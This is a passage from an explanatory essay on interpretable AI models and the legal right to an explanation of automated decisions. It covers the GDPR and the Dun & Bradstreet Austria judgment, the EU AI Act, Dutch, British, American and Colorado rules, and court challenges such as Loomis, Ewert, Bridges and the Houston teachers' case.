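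Rudin's proposal is harder to apply to images and text, because a weight on a single pixel or letter means nothing to a reader. One approach is the concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts that people can name and then calculates its answer from them. An X-ray model might first estimate whether the image shows cloudy lungs, fluid or a chest tube, then add up those estimates using weights that people can inspect. A doctor who saw a large positive weight on "chest tube" could object to the model's reliance on it.

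Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work at Guide Labs with Julius Adebayo, who led the experiments with planted hospital tags. The team built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and a program that used them to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They added a layer between the body of the network and its output. This layer scores each possible next word by summing contributions from concepts. Users can see which concepts, parts of the prompt and training data any passage the model writes relates to, and can turn a concept up or down without retraining.

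The team trained models of different sizes, with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the layer reduced performance by a small amount that stayed constant with scale, and that larger models matched the human-readable concepts better. The finished model came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models also had more training, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance.

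These are the developer's claims about its own product, and they need independent testing. The model is also interpretable in a weaker sense than three rules about age and past crimes. The contributions add up exactly to the output, but an ordinary opaque network determines how strongly each concept applies. Madsen and colleagues also allow part of each prediction to come from information that no named concept captures. A user could learn that the concept "pneumonia" raised a score without learning that a hospital's name had activated it, although tracing the output back to the prompt might help reveal this.

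A readable model can still have a coverage gap that readers miss, because reading it shows only what it learned. The slope in the blood-test example was easy to read, but nothing about it showed that it was wrong for group B. A library of concepts has a similar limit. If the training data include nobody with a certain condition, the model has no evidence of what that condition implies, and someone reading a sensible list of concepts won't notice the omission unless they are looking for it.

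Comparing the training data with the people the model will judge is a better way to see who is missing. *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2025) presents a framework for explaining how two datasets from the same field differ. Before training or buying a model, a hospital could use such a comparison to find out that the training data contain hardly any patients over 80. It would still need labelled cases from those patients to find out whether the gap matters.

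## Why the law asks for explanations of automated decisions

Lawmakers require explanations of automated decisions mostly to let people contest decisions made about them, rather than to find bad training data. It is hard to contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it.

Suppose a lender refuses a loan to a self-employed carpenter. The lender's records may still list a debt she repaid years ago. If the records are right, the model may be using something it shouldn't, such as her sex. Or every input may be correct and lawful, but the rule may not fit her case, for instance if the model penalises irregular income and her customers pay late but always pay.

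If a loan applicant is rejected because of a debt she has already repaid, an explanation that includes this reason allows her to send the lender the receipt. If the reason given is her sex, she has grounds for a legal complaint. If it is her irregular income, she knows what to argue about but still lacks evidence that people like her repay their loans. The lender may have that evidence, or nobody may have it.

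### Arguments for and against a right to an explanation

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that institutions have a moral duty to explain their decisions, as long as the burden on them is tolerable. People can't avoid dealing with institutions that have power over them, such as banks, employers and welfare offices. To protect their interests, they need to be able to plan ahead to meet the rules, and to hold the institution to account if it treats them badly. Vredenburgh calls this informed self-advocacy and considers it important enough to justify the duty. She argues that institutions should tell people which rules produced a decision and what is supposed to justify those rules.

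On this view, a lender would owe the carpenter more than a list of factors. The main justification for a rule a model has learned is that it fitted past cases, so if she asks why the rule is fair to her, part of the answer is who the past borrowers were.

Most American proposals in 2021 aimed to regulate AI systems in advance. In *The Right to Contest AI*, published that year, the American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that individuals should also have a right to contest AI decisions. They model this right on due process, the principle that the state must give people notice and a hearing before it takes something from them. They classify such rights by whether the law prescribes a detailed procedure or a general standard, and by whether it guarantees only a procedure or also defines what the person is entitled to. The second distinction matters if, for example, a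 lender refuses a carpenter a loan because its model penalises irregular income. If no law defines what would make the refusal wrong, the lender can listen to her, confirm the reason, and refuse her again.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale object in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to an explanation puts the burden on the person harmed, who usually lacks the time, money and expertise to use it, and who probably wants the organisation to do something rather than explain itself. They put more hope in duties on the organisation, such as impact assessments, certification and outside audits. Many people don't even know their rights. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) cites a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, nearly two in five of whom did not know they could ask for a human to intervene in an automated decision.

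The strength of this objection depends on the fault. The carpenter is the best person to spot a debt she has already repaid, and an outside auditor would probably miss it. But she would struggle to discover that the training data were unrepresentative, which shows up only across many people's cases. The two approaches are compatible, and Kaminski and Urban present the right to contest as an addition to regulation.

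Companies also object that people will use explanations to game the model. This isn't always a problem. If the carpenter learns that the size of the loan counts against her and asks for a smaller one, the lender's risk falls. Gaming does more damage when the model relies on something that only happened to correlate with repayment in the training data, such as the time of day when people applied, because applicants could change that without becoming more likely to repay. So a lender that fears gaming may also have reason to worry that its model relies on such shortcuts.

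### Does the GDPR contain such a right?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the European Union since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her data and to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision.

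None of these provisions contains the word "explanation", but recital 71, in the preamble, says that people should be able to obtain an explanation of the decision reached.

The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes many high-stakes decisions. For example, the article doesn't normally apply if a radiologist makes the diagnosis after looking at a classifier's output. A separate directive covers the police and criminal courts. But companies can't avoid the article just by having one calculate a score and another act on it. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes the EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in *SCHUFA*. The court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone.

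Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, doubted that the GDPR entitles anyone to an explanation of a particular decision. The legislators had left explanations out of Article 22, and the recital that mentions them isn't binding. The phrase "the logic involved" also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which cover what an organisation must tell people when it obtains their data. No decision exists at that point, so the phrase could refer only to how the system works in general. They concluded that people have a limited right to be informed.

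In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest decisions. They also questioned the distinction between explaining a system and explaining one of its decisions. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, anyone who fully understands the model and knows the input can work out the decision. This argument is good for a model made of three rules but less persuasive for a network with seven million parameters, which nobody understands fully enough to work out its decisions this way.

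Others, including Brkan and Bonnet in *Legal and Technical Feasibility of the GDPR's Quest for Explanation*, derived a right to an explanation from several articles read together. A 2018 post on Oxford Law Blogs pointed out that an organisation can't inform people of the criteria behind a decision unless it knows them, so to that extent the algorithm may not be a black box. AlgoSoc reports that by 2023 Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the Court of Justice, had read Article 15 as covering the reasons for a particular result.

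### Counterfactual explanations as an answer

While lawyers were still arguing about this, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018) that organisations give people counterfactual explanations, whether or not the law required any. The explanations were meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change to get a better result next time.

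To find a counterfactual, a program looks for an altered case x′ that minimises

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real case, f is the model's score, y′ is the score needed for approval, and λ sets how closely the altered case must reach it. The distance d adds up the change in each feature, divided by how far people typically are from the median for that feature.

Suppose the carpenter would have got the loan if she had earned €3,000 more or owed €2,000 less. If incomes typically differ from the median by €10,000 and debts by €1,000, dividing each change by the typical difference gives distances of 0.3 and 2. The program reports the change in income because its distance is smaller, even though she might find it much easier to pay off €2,000 of debt. The choice of distance affects what she learns, which is one reason to give her several counterfactuals.

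This type of explanation has an advantage in a dispute because it is easy to check. A court's expert can change the income, run the model once and see whether the decision changes. A claim that income contributed 0.2 to the score cannot be tested as simply because it depends on a baseline and a method of calculation.

A counterfactual can also expose an unlawful factor. According to PPC Land, the Dutch data protection authority cites the case of a Finnish man who learned that he would have received a loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. But counterfactuals can't show that a rule is wrong for a group. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell acknowledge that counterfactuals don't provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for fairness or racial bias. And the organisation usually chooses which explanation to give, so it can pick one that makes its decision look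 innocent.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled most of the dispute about the GDPR. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough.

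CK asked how the agency had reached this result. It gave her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Oddly, the information suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian federal court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, even though the agency had told her nothing more. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what she needed to know. The expert's list included

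- the data about her that the agency had used,
- the mathematical formula,
- the value that each factor received in her case, and
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

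The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. It reasoned that the main purpose of this information is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, and that these rights would not fully protect someone who couldn't understand the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain concisely and clearly the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, even if its model is complicated.

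Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to suffice. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The judgment says that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how", but the press release isn't binding.

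"Actually applied" amounts to a requirement that explanations be faithful. In CK's case, the court held that she was entitled to the profile on which the operator had based its refusal, and that the agency had to explain any difference between that profile and the result it had given her. The court did not give her a general way to check that an explanation is faithful.

Companies often reply that their model is a trade secret. Austrian law had generally denied access to data where it would reveal a trade secret, but the court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to protect a secret, or other people's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This could make explanations more reliable, because an authority or court that has the formula and the expertise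 to understand it can compare it with what the company told the applicant.

The case also supports Edwards and Veale's objection. CK won in 2019, but more than five years later she was still trying to find out why she was refused a €10 phone contract. Even then the case had to go back to Vienna, because the Court of Justice interprets EU law but leaves the national court to decide the dispute.

### What the reasons for one decision leave out

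Even if the carpenter receives everything this judgment entitles her to, she still won't know whether the training data included people like her. Two lenders could use the same formula. The first derived it from records that included 10,000 self-employed borrowers, among whom irregular income did predict default. The second had records of only 12 self-employed borrowers, so its model learned about irregular income almost entirely from people with salaried jobs. Both lenders refuse the carpenter and truthfully explain that her irregular income was the main reason. Their explanations are identical because they describe the formula and her data, which are the same in both cases.

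If the second lender disclosed that it had only 12 such borrowers, she would know there might be a problem. But the number alone wouldn't show whether the rule is right for self-employed people. Even with many such borrowers, a model may not receive the information it needs to treat the group differently.

Results for the group would be more useful, as in the blood-test example. If the model predicted that 80 of another 400 self-employed borrowers would default but only 40 did, the carpenter would have strong evidence that it overestimates the risk of default for people like her. Twelve borrowers would be too few to show this.

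The GDPR doesn't give the carpenter a right to any of this, because the right of access covers her own data and the logic applied to it. The list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted would not have been enough either. It could help show whether Dun & Bradstreet applied its formula consistently, but it didn't record whether people paid their bills.

### Two separate duties in the AI Act

Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* distinguishes substantive fairness, which includes accuracy and non-discrimination, from procedural fairness, which includes the right to an explanation. The EU's 2024 AI Act covers the two in separate articles. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. These include many medical devices, along with systems used in sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment, public benefits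 and policing.

| | Article 10: data | Article 86: explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Use training, validation and test data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose | Explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |
| Who has the duty | The provider, usually the developer | The deployer, the organisation that uses the system |
| Who benefits directly | Nobody has an individual right to see the data | A person whom the decision seriously affects |
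| Systems covered | High-risk systems trained on data | Systems in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |

Article 10 addresses unrepresentative data much more directly. It requires providers to look for gaps in the data and to take account of the people and places for which they intend the system. This is nearly a comparison of P_train with P_use, but a hospital may use the system on patients for whom the provider didn't intend it. The Act requires data to be "sufficiently representative" but doesn't set a numerical threshold.

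Providers must document their data for regulators and give deployers instructions that include, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. The carpenter's lender might therefore know that the model does badly on self-employed people, but Article 86 doesn't clearly require the lender to tell her.

Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in one respect, because it covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A patient whose X-ray a classifier misread would usually have no right to an explanation under Article 86, since most medical devices are high-risk under a part of the Act that the article doesn't cover. The Act would still protect the patient through Article 10's requirements for the classifier's data.

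Most of these rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 10. The National Law Review reports that they will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the postponement may not cover it, but a company could argue that the right it grants has no effect until the rules on high-risk systems apply.

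### Draft Dutch guidance and the British rules

Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) summarises draft guidance on explaining automated decisions under the GDPR, which the Dutch data protection authority published in April 2026. Under the draft, organisations must give everyone a general explanation, usually before the decision, and a personal one on request. The personal explanation must cover the data used as factors, their weights, the steps the algorithm took and how the data relate to the decision. The authority recommends a short overview with more detail for people who want it, and asks organisations to avoid vague words such as "may" and "possibly".

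In the draft, the authority is sceptical about explaining opaque models after the fact. PPC Land reports that the draft discusses SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals, and cites a study that found none of the available techniques complete enough for this purpose. The authority thinks no sufficient technique seems to exist yet for the most opaque models, so an organisation must establish whether it can meet its duty to explain before using one. Asking a language model to explain itself doesn't meet that duty.

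This goes further than the Court of Justice, which said that complexity is no excuse but didn't say that some models may be impossible to explain adequately. If the authority keeps this position, it will push lenders and public bodies towards interpretable models, much as Rudin wants. The draft's example of a readable model adds €5,000 per square metre to the price of a house in Groningen. Anyone can understand that, but a buyer can't tell from it which sales the figure came from.

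The consultation closed on 26 May 2026. The final guidance should appear later in the year, according to *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, CPDP's programme entry for a workshop that the authority ran that month. Until then, the draft shows only what the authority is likely to expect.

Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules on automated decisions. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. Organisations no longer need a contract, a law or explicit consent before making most significant decisions automatically, although tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must still give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

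The Act doesn't specify how detailed the information must be. People still have the right to meaningful information about the logic involved, but British courts may take the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment into account without having to follow it. These safeguards don't require an organisation to tell people who was in its training data.

### American rules

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to state the specific principal reasons. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The official commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender may cite "length of residence" without saying whether the period was too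 short.

The commentary allows different ways of choosing the reasons, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 25 for credit history. One permitted method compares these scores with the averages for people who only just passed. If those averages are 32 and 33, the gaps are 12 and 8, so income is the main reason. Another permitted method uses the averages for all applicants. If those are 26 and 36, the gaps are 6 and 11, so credit history is the main reason. Both answers are lawful. Shapley values depend on the choice of baseline in the same way.

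These notices might help reveal a shortcut. The lender has to disclose a principal reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness, and the commentary gives the age of a car as an example. If a model relied heavily on some irrelevant detail, thousands of refused applicants might receive notices naming it. The notices are less likely to reveal a coverage gap, because the carpenter's notice would just mention income.

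The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that a lender can't use a model so complicated that the lender can't give the real reasons for its decisions. Nor can the lender just tick the nearest item on a sample form. A regulator can easily withdraw guidance, and the bureau withdrew dozens of documents in May 2025. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, and neither has an exception for complicated models.

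Two states will add wider rules in 2027. California's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to an article on Mondaq, they include notices before use, risk assessments, a right to request access to information about the technology, and a right to opt out, with exceptions for some hiring and work-allocation decisions. The access right is the closest to the GDPR's, since it covers the system's logic and the outcome for the person. However, California's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks and hospitals hold under federal privacy laws, so the rules will protect borrowers and patients less than they might seem to.

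Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* became law on 14 May 2026 and replaced the state's earlier AI act. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as lending, insurance, employment, housing and public benefits, but not criminal justice. The law covers any system whose output materially influences the decision, even if an employee makes the final choice.

After an adverse decision, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also tell the person how to find out what types of personal data it used and where they came from. The person can have false information corrected and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". That reviewer must be able to understand the principal factors behind the output and must not simply defer to it. The right to correction doesn't extend to predictions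 or scores. The carpenter could correct the record of the debt she had repaid, but she would have to persuade the reviewer if she wanted to challenge a score based on accurate data.

Colorado requires developers to describe the categories of data they used for training, as far as they know them, and the system's known limitations. They must give this information to the organisations that use their systems, but not to the people those organisations judge. The requirement to describe categories is also loose, since a developer could presumably meet it by saying that it used loan applications and repayment records, without saying how many of the borrowers were self-employed.

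The law gives even less protection in medicine. It exempts medical devices that the federal Food and Drug Administration oversees, and most of its rules don't apply to hospitals and other health-care organisations that federal privacy law covers. People can't sue under the new law, although they keep any rights they had under older ones, such as the state's ban on discrimination. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and organisations usually get 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before the attorney general acts. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming it would take less than half of one employee's time.

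## What happened when people challenged automated decisions

CK's case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria depended on a right to an explanation. Other people have challenged scores in court under older rules, such as a defendant's right to accurate information at sentencing or a public body's duty to consider discrimination. The rule they used determined what they asked to see and what they had to prove.

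### A secret score in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The report the judge received before sentencing included his COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk on all three scales: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The judge cited the scores among his reasons for ruling out probation. He imposed sentences totalling 11 years, six of them in confinement.

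Loomis argued that he couldn't check the scores without knowing how COMPAS weighted the facts about him. Northpointe, the developer, treats the weighting as a trade secret, so the tool would be opaque even if it were simple. Loomis did receive a bar chart of his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, including his 12 earlier arrests. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court held that this was enough, because he could correct any wrong answers and argue that other facts about him made the scores misleading.

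Correcting Loomis's answers would not help if the weights were wrong for Wisconsin. Suppose 70% of people with 12 arrests in the developer's data reoffended, but Loomis's local police arrest people more readily, so only 50% of people with 12 arrests there reoffend. His score would then be too high even if every answer on his list were right.

Loomis's expert witness testified that the court didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. COMPAS had used a national sample, and Wisconsin had not yet tested the tool on its own population. Studies from other states conflicted. New York found the tool's accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 report for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study for the same system called the tool reliable, although its violence scale fell short of the usual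 standard. The Wisconsin Supreme Court said it was in no position to judge this research.

Instead, it required every report that contains COMPAS scores to warn the judge that

- the developer has refused to disclose how COMPAS weights the factors,
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals,
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk,
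- nobody has validated it on a Wisconsin population, and tools of this kind need constant checking as populations change, and
- its developer did not design it for sentencing.

Judges also may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence.

The fourth warning is an admission that the training data may be unrepresentative, but it is hard to act on. A judge who reads it learns that the defendant's score could be wrong, but not in which direction or by how much.

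Loomis lost, and the courts never established whether his scores were accurate. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without them, and the supreme court concluded that he had given them "little or no weight". Secrecy also hampered a second argument, that COMPAS treated Loomis worse because he was a man. Loomis believed it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed it compared men only with other men. He could not meet his burden of proving by clear and convincing evidence that the judge had relied on his sex.

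Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and received few answers. They had also turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief about COMPAS.

### Risk scales in Canadian prisons

Jeffrey Ewert is a Métis man serving two life sentences in Canada for murder and attempted murder. The prison service assessed him with five scales that psychologists use to judge whether someone is a psychopath or likely to reoffend. The scales were statistical and psychological instruments, not machine-learned classifiers, and their developers had built and tested them on mostly non-Indigenous people. Ewert wanted evidence that they were valid for Indigenous prisoners, and secrecy played no part in his case.

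He filed his first grievance in April 2000. The prison service replied that it knew of no such evidence and would seek an independent opinion, but it never obtained one. In 2005 it closed his grievance, saying a review was under way, and the courts then dismissed his first legal challenge as premature, partly because of that review. When his second challenge came to trial in 2015, there was still no sign that the service had done the research.

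Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that the scales probably worked differently for Indigenous people to some degree, but he couldn't say whether the bias was small enough to tolerate or profound. The government's expert testified that the scales were valid, but the trial judge found most of her evidence of little help.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada applied two legal tests to this evidence, and Ewert won on only one. He won under a statute that requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The appeal court had wanted proof that the scales gave false results for Indigenous people, or probably did, but the majority of the Supreme Court did not require this. The service had known of the concern since 2000 and had checked and abandoned other tools because of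 it, but it had done nothing about these five scales. To keep using them, it had to at least research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners.

Ewert lost on his constitutional claims. To win them, he had to show either that using the scales on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to the aim of predicting who would reoffend, or that the scales overestimated the risk those prisoners posed. Hart's evidence couldn't establish either. Because nobody had done the research, Ewert could prove that the prison service had failed to check the scales, but not that the scales had harmed him.

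The court needed to know how often Indigenous prisoners with similar scores reoffend, which an explanation of Ewert's own scores would not have shown.

The remedy was a declaration that the prison service had broken the law. It didn't overturn any decision about Ewert, who would have had to start new proceedings to challenge one. Two of the nine judges would have refused even the declaration, because they thought the statute only required the service to keep accurate records.

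### Face recognition in Wales and New Jersey

Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of live face recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The software, NeoFace Watch, was built with machine learning, and its workings were secret. Bridges objected to the practice as a whole, so his case didn't depend on why the software made any particular match.

His expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, said that the software can raise more false alarms for a group that is poorly represented in its training data, and that the police couldn't rule this out without knowing who was in the data. An executive from the software business replied that the exact make-up, scale and sources of the data were commercially sensitive. He disclosed only that the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. Jain thought this wasn't enough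 to tell whether the software was biased.

A police officer had also reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. He found that 98.5% of the false alerts concerned white north Europeans, almost the same share as among the correct ones, and concluded that he had seen no bias. But only about three false alerts concerned anyone else, and whether that indicates bias depends on how many other people passed the cameras. If they made up 1.5% of passers-by, the false-alarm rates were equal. If they made up 0.5%, their false-alarm rate was nearly three times that of white north Europeans, and if they made up 5%, it was only about a quarter as high. The police didn't know the true share because, to protect privacy, the system deletes the faces of people who don't trigger an alert.

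In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that the police had broken their duty to consider how a policy might discriminate. It noted that the officer had no figures for everyone the facial recognition cameras had scanned. The lower court had stressed the lack of firm evidence of bias, but the Court of Appeal said this "put the cart before the horse", since the duty exists to make public bodies find out. The police had never checked the software for bias, either directly or through independent verification. They also couldn't rely on officers reviewing each match, because officers make mistakes too and reviewing matches doesn't show whether the software picks out some groups too often.

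The judges didn't order the manufacturer to release its data, and the police may not need it. The police could arrange for the software to be tested on labelled photographs, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with gender classifiers.

The result was again a declaration. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Police use of facial recognition technology infringes European Convention on Human Rights*, the court in Bridges also found that the law gave officers too much discretion and that the force's data protection assessment was deficient.

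A criminal defendant identified by software has a more specific need for information about it. In New Jersey, prosecutors charged Francisco Arteaga with armed robbery after a face-recognition search by the New York police suggested him as a possible match and witnesses picked out his photograph. His lawyers asked for details that included the software's error rates and any edits to the image used in the search. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), an appeals court held that he was entitled to information about the software and the databases it searched. The court reasoned that, because the technology was so new, nobody could tell whether the information would help him until his lawyers had seen it.

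Even a published error rate would need careful reading, because a rate measured on clear portraits is a poor guide to accuracy on a blurred still from a shop's camera.

### Teachers' scores in Houston

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly with EVAAS, software from the company SAS. It estimates how much a teacher's students improved on standardised tests compared with the state average, and the district's ratings used

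index = estimated effect / standard error

where the standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is. A teacher with an index below −2 was "well below" average. If the estimated effect was −3 and the standard error was 1, the index was −3. With a standard error of 2, the same effect gave −1.5, which was only "below". In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract.

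The teachers' union and several teachers sued, asking for the algorithms and data needed to verify their scores. SAS refused to give these to the teachers or even to the district. The district admitted that it didn't audit the scores and that teachers couldn't reproduce their own with the information available to them. The teachers' expert had much more access to the computer code, but he couldn't reproduce the scores either. EVAAS, a statistical model, was complicated as well as secret, so publishing the formula might not have been enough for teachers to verify their scores.

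In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed a claim that SAS's secret scoring method denied teachers a fair chance to contest losing their jobs. The court considered a score accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly from the right data. Whether such a score measures good teaching was a separate question. An explanation of an individual score would therefore have had to let the teacher find a typing error or a software bug. This would be difficult because each score depends on a comparison with other teachers' students, and a mistake in their records could change it.

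The teachers also argued that the tests fed into the model didn't match the curriculum, according to the National Education Policy Center's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses' Findings about the EVAAS*. If so, a correctly calculated score could still penalise a teacher for following the district's curriculum.

The two sides settled in October 2017, so no trial determined whether the scores were accurate. The union's national body, the American Federation of Teachers, announced the agreement in *Federal Suit Settlement*. The district promised not to use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher who can't independently test or challenge the score.

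### Uber's suspended drivers

A regulator can act without checking whether any score was correct. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending drivers who had low customer ratings or whom it suspected of fraud. Uber permanently deactivated the accounts of drivers whose ratings stayed low. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) puts the fine at almost 2% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025. Uber has appealed.

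The National Law Review, which doesn't name the company, reports that 171 people had complained. The authority found that no human had assessed the cases and that the company had not been transparent enough. These procedural failures would break the GDPR even if every suspended driver had committed fraud.

A cut-off for customer ratings is hardly opaque once a company has disclosed it, though a fraud detector may be. In either case, a driver who knows the reason for a decision may be able to disprove that reason, like the carpenter with her receipt.

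The National Law Review adds that nominal review is unlikely to be enough. The reviewer needs the information, authority and ability to depart from the system's recommendation. Information may be the hardest of these to supply. Suppose passengers give drivers with foreign accents lower ratings. An employee who sees only a poor average would have no reason to suspect the ratings and would approve the suspension, much as clinicians followed a biased model. The driver might suspect the ratings, but Mills & Reeve stress that a human has to be available to hear him.

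### Do explanations make people less likely to appeal?

People who receive an explanation may use it to fight the decision, or it may persuade them to accept it. Researchers in Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read an explanation of how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. They then rated their intention to appeal on a seven-point scale. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release about the 2026 experiment, gives these averages:

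| Explanation | Intention to appeal |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI worked | 4.46 |
| How it reached this recommendation | 4.33 |

Participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, the headline finding is slightly overstated, because people with an explanation were still slightly inclined to appeal and their emotional trust was below the midpoint of 4.

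The researchers see this as a benefit because people who understand a process are more likely to think it fair. The argument has some merit, since someone who knows nothing about how a court used AI may assume it was misused and spend months appealing a sound ruling.

But explanations could also lead people to accept rulings that are wrong. A general account of how the AI works doesn't show whether it was right in a particular case, yet it lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93 for the more specific explanation. The UCD Smurfit School also reports that feeling respected was the strongest driver of the increase in trust, but a court can treat someone with respect and still decide wrongly. Still, learning that a process is generally reliable gives people some reason to think that it was right about them.

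It matters which appeals explanations prevent. Suppose 100 people lose their cases, 20 of them wrongly, and explanations cut the share who appeal from 60% to 45% in both groups. Appeals against sound rulings fall from 48 to 36, which saves trouble, but appeals against wrong rulings also fall, from 12 to 9. A useful explanation would reduce appeals against sound rulings and increase appeals against wrong ones. An experiment could test for this only if some of its rulings were wrong and their explanations included a clue to the mistake. It would also help to follow real litigants, who have more at stake than people imagining a defeat.

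A court or company that wants fewer appeals could choose the explanation that discourages them most, and the experiment by Correll and colleagues suggests that a true explanation could be enough.

### Who has to prove what

The outcome of these cases depended heavily on what the challenger had to prove.

| Challenge | The tool | What the challenger had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis | Secret | That the scores denied him accurate information, or that the judge relied on his sex | Lost, but the court required warnings |
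| Ewert, under the constitution | Not validated for Indigenous prisoners | That using the scales was irrational, or that they overestimated risk | Lost |
| Ewert, under the statute | As above | That the prison service had not taken reasonable steps to check | Won a declaration |
| Bridges | Secret and machine-learned | That the police had not made reasonable enquiries | Won a declaration |
| Arteaga | Machine-learned, details undisclosed | That the information bore on the reliability of the search | Won disclosure |
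| Houston teachers | Secret and complicated | That they could not check their scores | Claim survived, then settled |

None of the challengers proved that a tool was inaccurate for people like themselves. Those who won didn't have to, because they showed that an institution had failed to check its tool or to let anyone else check it. It seems reasonable to put the burden on the institution, since it can collect results for thousands of people and a challenger usually knows only her own.

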